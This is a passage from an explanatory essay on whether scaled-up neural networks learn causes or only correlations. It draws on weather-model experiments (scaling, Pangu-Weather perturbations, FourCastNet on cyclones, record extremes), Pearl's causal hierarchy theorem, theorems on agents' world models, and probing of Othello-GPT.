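Learned weather models also have scaling laws. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, measured them with a plain transformer that had few features specific to weather, so that the results would reflect scale rather than clever design. They chose training budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and trained networks of several sizes at each budget, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters overall. At a given budget, a larger network could process fewer examples. By fitting a curve to the losses, they found the best size for each budget:

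best number of parameters ∝ C^0.584

best number of examples ∝ C^0.431

With ten times as much compute, the best network has about 3.8 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.7 times as many examples, counting repeats. This puts somewhat more of the extra compute into parameters than the even split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for language models.

Within this range, the loss kept falling. The best network at the largest compute budget had 204 million parameters and matched Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a leading learned model. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took around 10²¹ FLOP, over ten times as much as training their network, so design and training method mattered a lot.

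They then used the formulas to plan two larger runs, one training a 385-million-parameter network with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the other a 1.24-billion-parameter network with 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP. In both runs, the loss levelled off before reaching the predicted value. The training data covered 1979 to 2016, or about 330,000 hourly examples, and the two runs went through it about 6 and 14 times, respectively. The networks had begun to fit the years they trained on at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Stronger measures against this narrowed the gap between training and test results for the larger network, but did not bring its loss down to the prediction.

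Subramanian and colleagues think a shortage of data is the most likely cause. The larger run used less than 1% of GPT-3's training compute, so the limit appeared early. Language model developers can look for more text, but the weather record grows by only one year each year. Weather researchers could generate more examples with physics-based models, but the extra information would then come from equations that people wrote. So the claim that scaling compute alone is enough fails here at quite a modest scale. Whether scaling both compute and data would be enough remains untested, because nobody has a much longer weather record to train on.

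### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

Low forecast error doesn't show whether a network has learned how air behaves or only which weather maps tend to follow which. To investigate this, Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather, a network developed at Huawei, situations unlike its training data and checked whether its response followed known physics (*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, 2023).

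They started with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather ever is on a real day. The network would normally predict some change even from this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + forcing

N(…) is the network's prediction, and the forcing is any steady push the experimenters add. If they add nothing, the average atmosphere stays exactly as it is, so any change after they disturb it must come from the disturbance.

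In all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments with the network, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards much as theory predicts. Signals in real air take time to travel, but nothing in the network's design prevents a local change from affecting the whole globe at the next step, which is what Hakim and Masanam had expected to see.

The hardest test began with an area of low pressure about five kilometres up, without the winds that would normally circle it. Outside the tropics, air is rarely so far out of balance. After an hour, the network had added a flow of about 5 metres a second towards the low. After three hours, the flow had reached about 10 metres a second and turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation would turn it in the northern hemisphere. By six hours, it ran almost parallel to the pressure contours, which is the normal balance. On the equator, where the rotation doesn't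 turn the wind, the air flowed straight towards the centre of the low.

In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam used Pangu-Weather to simulate weak storms over the tropical Atlantic in average summer conditions. Storms that started less than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure did not strengthen, but deeper ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from one of these hurricanes, it died away. This is the correct result, because hurricanes draw their energy from the heat released by condensing vapour, although Pangu-Weather does not explicitly calculate that heat.

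The other two experiments also gave realistic results. Steadily heating the tropical air by 0.1 °C a day set off waves that reached the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. A disturbance over the North Pacific in winter developed into a series of storms with fronts, while the same disturbance in summer produced much weaker storms.

The agreement is mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They also examined only the network's predictions, so their experiments don't identify a mechanism inside Pangu-Weather like the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in the parameters of their modular-addition network.

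A more recent paper, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether forecasts of tropical cyclones combine wind and pressure correctly. Lower pressure at the centre normally goes with stronger wind. FGN's training scores each quantity separately at each place, so it doesn't directly reward getting the combination right. FGN's winds were too weak, but after allowing for this, Chalumeau and colleagues found that wind and pressure varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analyses.

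### Tiny errors that fail to grow

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested whether six learned models reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that leads to Lorenz's limit. They ran each model from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared the results with those of a physics-based model with cells 2.5 kilometres wide.

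None of the six models reproduced the error growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth at all, which would mean that accurate enough observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others the errors grew fast, but only because of numerical noise. With some models this noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same network on a different type of processor.

Selz and Craig found that a model's size and architecture were largely irrelevant, even though the models with a stated size ranged from 31 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They suspected the training data instead.

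Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that suspicion on a simple artificial system in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss on records of the system that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but failed to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step came close to reproducing that growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

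Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, but errors in the 1-hour network's forecasts grew more like those in a physics-based model. This is weaker evidence than the results from the artificial system, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and can introduce a new error each time. The 1-hour network also generated fine detail that ERA5 barely contains.

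Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. On ERA5, such a network was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network. A physics-based model breaks down when run backwards because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. The backward network's success might suggest that it learned weather as a reversible process. In the artificial system, networks of the same design lost this ability when they trained on complete data, so what they learned about the direction of time depended on how much of the system the data showed.

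More compute therefore seems unlikely to restore the missing growth, and changing the loss or the architecture has not restored it. Finer data might, but could make everyday forecasts worse. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the networks forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without picking up the errors those motions bring. This lack of realism improves their forecasts, at least over the first week or so.

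### Cyclones missing from the training data

Sun and colleagues studied whether a neural network can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. They removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, and then tested it on cyclones of the highest category.

They discarded every moment from 1979 to 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including cyclones of roughly category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data, and on data missing a random quarter but still containing the strong cyclones. They tested the networks on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals.

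The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they usually predicted storms that were too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their 255 forecasts per training set had the pressure falling below 970 hectopascals. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and their five-day forecasts never put the pressure below 980 hectopascals. These networks still predicted cyclone paths and ordinary global weather as well as the others did, so a user who checked only the average scores would have had no warning that they failed on strong cyclones.

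A physics-based model doesn't need examples in the same way, because its equations apply to strong storms as well as weak ones. FourCastNet evidently had not learned a rule that held for storms of every strength. Even the version trained on all the data did not keep wind and pressure in proper balance within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre.

Sun and colleagues' networks transferred what they had learned about strong cyclones from one ocean to another. When the training data left out strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks could still forecast many of them there. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms, the network trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the one trained on everything. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, probably because they form by a different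 mechanism. A network that had only memorised what happens at each location should not have been able to transfer what it learned between oceans.

Removing a random quarter of the data did no harm, so the amount of data was not the problem. The network needed examples of strong tropical cyclones, though these could come from any region. Sun and colleagues didn't vary the size of the network, so their experiment can't rule out that a much larger one would have extrapolated better.

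### Record heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather in a warming climate provides a natural version of this test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for places where the weather in 2020 broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, though many came from the same events at neighbouring points.

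In these record-breaking cases, HRES was more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Fuxi, at almost every forecast range, although most of the learned models had done better on weather overall. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were held close to the old maximum. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns and have trouble going beyond them.

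But testing only cases in which a record occurred favours a model that predicts too many records, because its false alarms don't count against it. Zhang and colleagues recognised this, and HRES also beat the learned models in their checks that counted false alarms. A later study by Biegert and colleagues, with Zhang as second author, found that the ranking of the models depends heavily on the measure used. These are its results for heat records in 2022, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

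| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more records but raised more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues measured separately how much information each forecast contained and how well its values matched the outcomes, which is its calibration. All four models had roughly similar information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration. The table gives little evidence that larger learned models miss fewer records. Aurora has about 35 times as many parameters as GraphCast and missed slightly more heat records, though the two also differ in design and training data.

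Much of this caution comes from the usual training target, which is to minimize squared error. Suppose a town has an even chance of 30 °C or 40 °C tomorrow. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35 °C, even though that temperature is unlikely. A network trained this way will therefore seldom forecast a record, even when its input contains good evidence that one is possible.

Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing learned models that forecast a range of outcomes. WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's physics-based system at forecasting whether a heat record would occur three days later, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's runs, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, so many of its misses came from an easily fixed bias. However, the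 corrected forecasts still had worse overall scores for extremes.

This result covers one variable in one year, and it depends partly on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. The learned models did worse than ECMWF's physics-based system on heat records at some times of day when checked against ERA5. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, though by less, with 50–52% of records above all their forecasts compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

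Even with the new training target, FGN underestimated the strongest winds in Chalumeau and colleagues' test on cyclones from 2025, although it predicted the path better than ECMWF's system for about 90% of 41 storms. ERA5 also makes cyclone winds too weak, and FGN's intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's sharper analyses. Better data look more promising here than another change of target. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extreme events from climate simulations to the training data, or building known physical laws into the networks.

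The success with heat records is consistent with the removed-cyclone experiment. A temperature can be a record for one place in one month and still be common elsewhere, so a network that transfers between regions may have seen many similar cases. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere in the world from the training data, so their network had no similar cases to learn from.

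### What kind of correlations these are

Premise 1 of the weather-simulator argument is that training fits correlations. If this means matching today's weather map to a similar one from the past, the premise is false of these networks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting this way would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but the networks need only about 40. So they must break the weather down into relationships that they can recombine in new situations.

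A defender of the premise could say that those relationships are still correlations. Storms in dry air tend to weaken in ERA5, so the network may have needed only that correlation to predict the dry hurricane. This reply is less convincing for the low without winds, because the network had few if any such cases to copy. It may have learned a more local rule, that air accelerates towards low pressure and turns as it moves. But that rule is close to the law of motion, and it counts as a correlation only in the broad sense that makes premise 1 true almost by definition.

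The experiment with removed cyclones supports a narrower version of the premise. The relationships FourCastNet learned held for cyclones in another ocean but not for much stronger ones, whereas the physical laws hold for both. A network can therefore learn part of the physics without any indication of where that learning stops being reliable. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to rely on the network in unprecedented conditions, and low average error is no evidence that the defect is absent.

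These experiments also offer little support for the claim that scale alone is enough. Researchers improved forecasts of record heat by changing the training target, and restored forecasts of strong cyclones by putting suitable examples back into the data. The largest runs in the scaling study used the same 38 years of weather repeatedly, and the extra compute improved results less than the formula had predicted.

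## Can a system trained on correlations come to know causes?

The ERA5 weather records describe what the atmosphere did without anyone experimenting on it. Pangu-Weather learned from these records alone, but when Hakim and Masanam introduced disturbances, it responded much as real air would. FourCastNet learned the same way and failed on storms stronger than any in its training data. Critics of scale can argue that it failed because records show which events occur together but not what causes them, and a bigger computer can't extract information the records don't contain.

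The best-known critic of this kind is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for methods that let computers reason with probabilities. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl said that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting". He was impressed that curve fitting had solved so many problems, but thought a machine could never use it to work out what would happen if someone banned cigarettes. He called this limit "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

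### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what you can infer from an observation, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second, doing, covers the results of an intervention, such as whether your headache will go away if you take an aspirin. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether your headache would have gone away if you hadn't taken the aspirin.

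The notation distinguishes the levels. P(rain | low) is the chance of rain on days when the barometer happens to read low, while P(rain | do(low)) is the chance of rain if someone forces it to read low.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example in which the levels lead to different conclusions. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves all the resistant patients who take it, but all the others who take it die. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

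Out of 1,000 patients, 290 get the drug and 215 of them survive, or 74%. Of the 710 who don't get it, 227 survive, or 32%. The drug looks like a great success in these records because the doctors chose well which patients to give it to. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only the 250 resistant patients would survive, whereas 400 would survive if nobody took it.

Questions at the third level can't be answered from these two survival figures alone. Of the 483 patients who went without the drug and died, only about 10 would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate the number because they wrote the example and know how each patient would respond.

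### A barometer and the rain

A smaller example shows why the records alone are not enough. Suppose a town records each day whether its barometer read low or high and whether the day was wet or dry. The two agree on 90% of days, with 45% low and wet and 45% high and dry. Another 5% are low and dry, and the remaining 5% are high and wet.

At least three arrangements would produce exactly these records. Low readings might cause rain, rain might cause low readings, or some hidden condition, such as air pressure, might affect both. If the reading and the rain each follow the hidden condition about 94.7% of the time, independently of each other, they agree 90% of the time.

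| What causes what | Chance of rain if someone forces the reading low | Chance of a low reading if someone makes it rain |
|---|---|---|
| The reading causes rain | 90% | 50% |
| Rain causes the reading | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden condition causes both | 50% | 50% |

A neural network trained to predict rain from the reading can reach an average loss of about 0.47 bits a day at best, in all three cases. A larger network might reach that loss sooner, but nothing in the records could then improve it further. It would predict the rain as well as anyone can, but it would have no basis for predicting what would happen if you moved the needle by hand.

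The order of events would help a little. If the needle always fell before the rain started, the rain could hardly have caused the fall. The hidden condition could still cause both, and with real barometers that is roughly what happens.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They describe a system as a set of equations, each of which sets the value of one variable from other variables and random outside influences. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. The full set of equations determines the answers to questions at all three levels, but researchers and learning programs normally have only the data it produces.

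The causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one level almost never determine the answers at the next level up. Here "almost never" means that if you picked a system at random from all the possible ones, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. Answering a question at some level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

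When some of a system's variables are related, observations alone never determine the effects of interventions. For any such system, you can build another that produces the same records but in which one hidden variable controls everything you observe. In the second system, intervening on one observed variable has no effect on the others, whatever it did in the original.

Conversely, a treatment can work without leaving any trace in the records. In another of their examples, two coin tosses determine who is treated and who recovers. Without intervention, patients get the treatment if the coins match, and recover if the first coin is heads. Treatment and recovery then look unrelated, just as they would if separate coins decided them. But the equations also let a treated patient recover when the first coin is tails and the second is heads. Those coins don't match, so such a patient gets the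 treatment only if someone intervenes. If a doctor treats everyone, 75% recover instead of 50%.

The theorem applies directly to scaling. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the hierarchy is separate from the usual limits on computation. A system that can only represent questions at one level cannot answer questions at a higher one, however much time, memory or data it has. This is a stronger result than most critics of deep learning can offer, because it would hold for a computer of any size. It also applies to any other learner, including a person who could only watch.

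### What assumptions can add

Epidemiologists concluded that smoking causes cancer without making anyone smoke, so the theorem can't mean that observations are useless for finding causes. Bareinboim and colleagues say that it is not a general impossibility result. Researchers can often work out the effect of an intervention by combining observations with assumptions about the system's structure, such as which variables could affect which.

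*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about causes is missing from observations. It considers systems of yes-or-no variables with no hidden common causes, in which every combination of values sometimes occurs. If you also know which variables directly affect which, the observations supply nearly everything else. If you don't, but can assume that variables look unrelated only when the causal structure makes them so, then apart from some small terms the missing information is at most about log₂(n!) bits, the amount needed to put n variables in causal order.

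Identifying which of the barometer and the rain is the cause takes log₂ 2, or one bit, of information. Ten variables have 3,628,800 possible causal orders, so about 22 bits would be enough to pick one, which is tiny compared with the size of a training set. But in the general case all those orders fit the same observations, so a longer record would not help to choose between them.

A neural network also brings assumptions to its data, called its inductive bias. If it tends to learn simple local rules, and the world follows such rules, it may pick the right causal account from the many that fit the data. This may be why Pangu-Weather responded correctly to disturbances, though it also had an unusually complete record, with fewer hidden causes than in most subjects. The theorem allows for such lucky or well-designed guesses, but it means that applying more compute to the same records can't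 verify them.

### Causal claims in text

Language models learn from text written by people who ran experiments, read about them, and argued about what caused what, rather than from columns of barometer readings. In 2023 Pearl told his co-author Dana Mackenzie that he no longer thought the restrictions between levels held for such systems, since text can contain information about interventions and about what might have been (Mackenzie 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*).

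Pearl tried one of his own puzzles on ChatGPT. A captain signals to two soldiers, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. ChatGPT at first digressed into the dangers of shooting people. After some prompting, it explained that the other soldier's shot would have been enough, and Pearl gave this answer an A+.

The barometer records show why text makes such a difference. Suppose the town adds a column for who set the reading, and that on 100 days a clerk set the needle at random, choosing low on half of them. If readings cause rain, about 45 of the 50 days with a forced low reading will be wet. If they don't, about 25 will be. To predict the enlarged records well, a network must learn whether readings cause rain. It is still trained to predict past records, but the records now describe interventions. Libraries also contain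 many records of interventions, along with many false ones.

Pearl still did not think ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that if you gave it a problem about inoculations with the same structure, you would have to prompt it all over again. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al.) takes a similar view. It suggests that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the relevant causal facts, and the model learned how statements of such facts go together. The model would then be reciting causal knowledge as a parrot recites words, and the paper's tests suggested that the models of the time were weak even at that.

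Most people also learned from a book that smoking causes cancer, so recitation can't be the whole objection. The more important question is whether the system can use what it learned in a case that no text describes. Pearl's complaint about inoculations is about this ability, which researchers can test with invented variables and unfamiliar causal arrangements. A system that only recited facts would do badly on these tests, but one that had learned how causes combine could answer without having read about the particular case. Pearl's remark was about ChatGPT in early 2023, so it is weak evidence about later models.

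### Systems that act

Reinforcement learning systems make their own interventions, so their training data include the results of their actions. Bareinboim and colleagues use reinforcement learning as their example of machine learning at the level of doing. In 2023 Pearl placed it slightly lower, at "level one and three-fourths". A program that learns chess this way can find out that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but in his view it can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or about combining two actions it has only tried separately.

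That is true of a program that keeps a separate score for each move in each position, but it seems too strong for a neural network, which can apply what it learned from similar positions. AlphaGo Zero constantly chose good moves in positions it had never seen. It was also given the exact rules of Go, so it did not have to learn how each move would change the board, whereas a robot or software agent usually has to learn the effects of its actions.

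The causal hierarchy theorem is therefore a weak objection to a system that can run experiments. The obstacle for such a system is practical, because it can test only what it can change, and some tests are slow, expensive or dangerous. Extra compute speeds up trials in a simulator but not trials in a hospital.

### Why an adaptable agent needs a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind asked what a system must already know if it copes well when its environment changes.

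Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Experimenters intervene on the world in many ways, tell the agent what they have changed, and record what it decides. The agent's regret is the difference between its average score and the best possible one. Richens and Everitt proved that if regret is zero under all these interventions, the agent's decisions reveal the complete causal structure of everything that affects the score, including variables it never observes. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the score but not its average.

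The barometer example illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent gets a point for correctly guessing whether the day is wet, without looking at the sky or the instrument. The experimenters announce that they will force the reading low with probability q, and otherwise force the day to be dry. If low readings cause rain, the chance of a wet day is 0.9q. The agent should switch its guess from dry to wet when this chance passes one half, at q = 0.56. An observer who sees the switch can divide 0.5 by 0.56 to recover the 90%. If readings don't cause rain, the chance is 0.5q, which never exceeds one half, so the agent never has a reason to switch.

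If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from them will be slightly inaccurate. If the agent switched at q = 0.6 instead, the observer would calculate 83% rather than 90%. Just before switching, the agent would have been giving up about 0.08 points per guess. Richens and Everitt proved that for small regrets, the largest possible error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, though the model may omit weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions after any such change, even for a different goal.

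They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out how their symptoms now relate to their diseases. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms. The theorem implies that a medical AI that adapted to all such changes as well as the doctor would need causal knowledge as good as the doctor's.

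The original proof covered only decisions, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, that affect the score directly rather than by changing the world. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended it to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot using tools in a factory.

### Agents that can reach many goals

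Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue many goals. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves it from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then reaching another.

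Suppose a robot has to press a button 100 times, and each press sometimes opens a door. The robot can choose one of two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the door opens on 70% of presses, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" at about k = 70. Repeating this for every state and action gives experimenters a table of what each action does, without looking inside the agent.

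The bound on the error in each probability P is:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Suppose an event has a probability of 50% and the agent's failure rate is 10%. If the agent can handle 100 steps, the recovered probability is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. If it can handle 10,000, the margin is about 0.75 points. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best one on 10,000-step goals must have a fairly accurate model, with a margin of about 7 points.

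The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, the 100-step agent's model can be wrong by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable on average and know almost nothing about rare events, which were also FourCastNet's weakness.

Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that always takes the best action for immediate goals, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

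Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything, never acts at random, and stays within the failure rate on every goal tested. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes all three conditions. The agent may act partly at random and needs to do well only on average across the goals. For an agent that can't see the whole world, Nayebi proved a weaker result, that it must keep some memory that separates situations in which its best predictions differ. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the world.

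Nayebi also found that the recovered model reaches Pearl's level of doing, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention, but does not generally reach the level of imagining. For example, knowing that a door opens on 70% of button presses doesn't tell you whether a kick would have opened it on a day when the robot pressed the button and the door stayed shut.

The model can be incomplete even at the level of doing. Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which two features change together, where one causes the other within a single step. An agent can reach every goal without knowing which is the cause, because it only needs to know how its actions change the pair. It would need to know which is the cause if someone altered the environment so that one feature no longer responded as before. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing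 new goals in a familiar one.

### What the agent theorems leave open

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an essay on the 2024 theorem, makes two criticisms. One is that the agent learns of each intervention directly, as if it had a sense organ outside the world, while real agents have to notice what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply in their paper that adapting to a change you know about is easier than adapting to one you don't, so whatever knowledge the easier task requires, the harder one requires too. This is a good answer about what an agent must know, but it also means that the theorem doesn't show how an agent would detect the change.

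The essay's other criticism is that the theorem is only about behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may not contain anything like a model that it consults when deciding. Economists can similarly work out a person's preferences from a series of bets without supposing that the person has a table of numbers in their head. Richens and colleagues accept this. They say the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

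If understanding is a matter of performance, the theorems show that a system that copes with new situations as well as a person, across enough kinds of change, must have causal information in some form. This rules out one position that critics of scale might want to hold, that such a system could have learned only correlations that carry no information about causes. If understanding is an inner state, the theorems don't help settle whether the system has it.

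The theorems don't show that training will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, and that it will then fail to adapt. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore also limits what an agent can do. A supporter of scale can correctly say that a capable enough agent must know causes, and a critic can correctly answer that an agent without the right data will never be capable enough. They disagree about what text, trial and error, and the biases of neural networks supply in practice, which only experiments can settle.

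### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on this question uses Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid. A player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type network on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Its only task was to predict legal next moves.

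A network might do this by learning which moves tend to follow which. But whether a move is legal depends on the colour of the discs all over the board, and an early move can still affect which moves are legal many turns later. Keeping track of the board might be more efficient.

Researchers look for this with a probe, a small program they train to read some fact from the network's internal activity, in this case the state of each square. Richens and Everitt report that the network did represent the board and that, as Neel Nanda found in 2023, it did so linearly, meaning that a probe could recover the state of a square by taking a weighted sum of the network's internal values.

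A probe can read the board correctly even if the network doesn't use the board. The information might be there as a by-product, or the probe might have computed the board from the moves. Richens and colleagues note that this kind of research often leaves it unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe, or both. A linear probe makes the second explanation less likely, because a weighted sum is too simple to implement the rules of Othello.

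Li and colleagues answered the first worry by changing the network's internal activity partway through its calculation so that it represented a different board. They left the list of moves as it was, but the network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the new board. This worked even for boards unlike any in its training data, where it could not have relied on remembered sequences.

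Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from such edits can become circular, because saying that a system responds consistently when you intervene on its model is close to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning applies to arguments that assume this consistency, but Li and colleagues observed it in an experiment that could easily have turned out otherwise. If the board had been a by-product, the edit would have done nothing, and if the network had been a collection of memorized sequences, the edit would probably have produced nonsense.

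Othello is an easy case in another way, because the moves completely determine the board. There is no hidden cause like air pressure, and only one set of rules fits all the games. So the experiment shows that a network trained to predict can build a working model of what lies behind its data when the data are enough to determine it. It doesn't show that a network can tell whether a barometer causes rain or only accompanies it.

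### Orbits and moving objects

Planets' orbits are a harder test because the network has to discover a law, not just a state. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't explain this failure, because orbits contain enough information to work out how the sun's pull weakens with distance. A planet four times as far from the sun as another takes eight times as long to orbit it. On a circular path, acceleration is proportional to the distance divided by the square of the time, so the outer planet's acceleration is 4/64, or one sixteenth, of the inner planet's. Four times the distance therefore gives one sixteenth of the pull, as Newton's inverse-square law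 states. Newton also had to assume that force is proportional to acceleration, but he could infer the law from observations without intervening on the planets.

The network predicted well without finding the law of force, although its data could have led it there. Johannes Kepler had done the same before Newton. He described the orbits as ellipses, with no account of force, and his description is accurate enough to predict where Mars will be next month. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that accurate prediction always means a network has found the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that a network couldn't find the law, since a wider range of tasks, such as predicting the motion of spacecraft and colliding bodies, would make a single law of force more useful than separate rules for each.

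In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether scale would solve this kind of problem. They trained models of different sizes to generate videos of simple objects moving and colliding according to the laws of mechanics. More data and larger models gave very accurate results for situations like those in training, and also helped with new combinations of familiar elements. But the models still failed in situations outside the range of the training data, where they tended to copy the most similar example they had seen instead of applying the general rule.

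This matches FourCastNet's results with cyclones. It is also mixed evidence on premise 2 of the weather-simulator argument. The improvement on new combinations is more than a better fit to known cases. But a video model that had learned how objects move could handle speeds it had not seen before, and scaling alone did not produce such a model in these experiments. The models and their simulated worlds were small compared with commercial systems, so the result is a reason not to rely on scale alone, but it does not show that scale could never succeed.

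### What "only correlations" can mean

The phrase "only correlations" can describe a network's training data or what the network has learned from it. When Pearl called deep learning curve fitting, he was mainly talking about the data and the questions they can answer. If the data are passive observations and come with no assumptions, the claim is right, and more compute won't change that. But it doesn't hold for a language model trained on a million accounts of experiments, or for a robot that has pushed things to see if they fall over.

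The phrase is harder to defend as a description of the network itself. A correlation is a relation between two columns of data and does not cause anything. But changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, and removing the frequencies in the modular-addition network made its performance collapse. Researchers can likewise alter the temperature in a physics-based weather model to see what follows. Training produced the networks' mechanisms by fitting correlations, but the mechanisms themselves help cause the output.

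A critic can still say that a mechanism inside the network is not knowledge of a mechanism outside it. A network that predicts rain from a barometer has internal states that cause its forecasts, but those states would be the same whether or not the barometer caused the rain. Internal states count as knowledge of causes only if they change in the right way when something in the world changes. Othello-GPT passes this test for board positions, but the orbit network did not pass it for forces.

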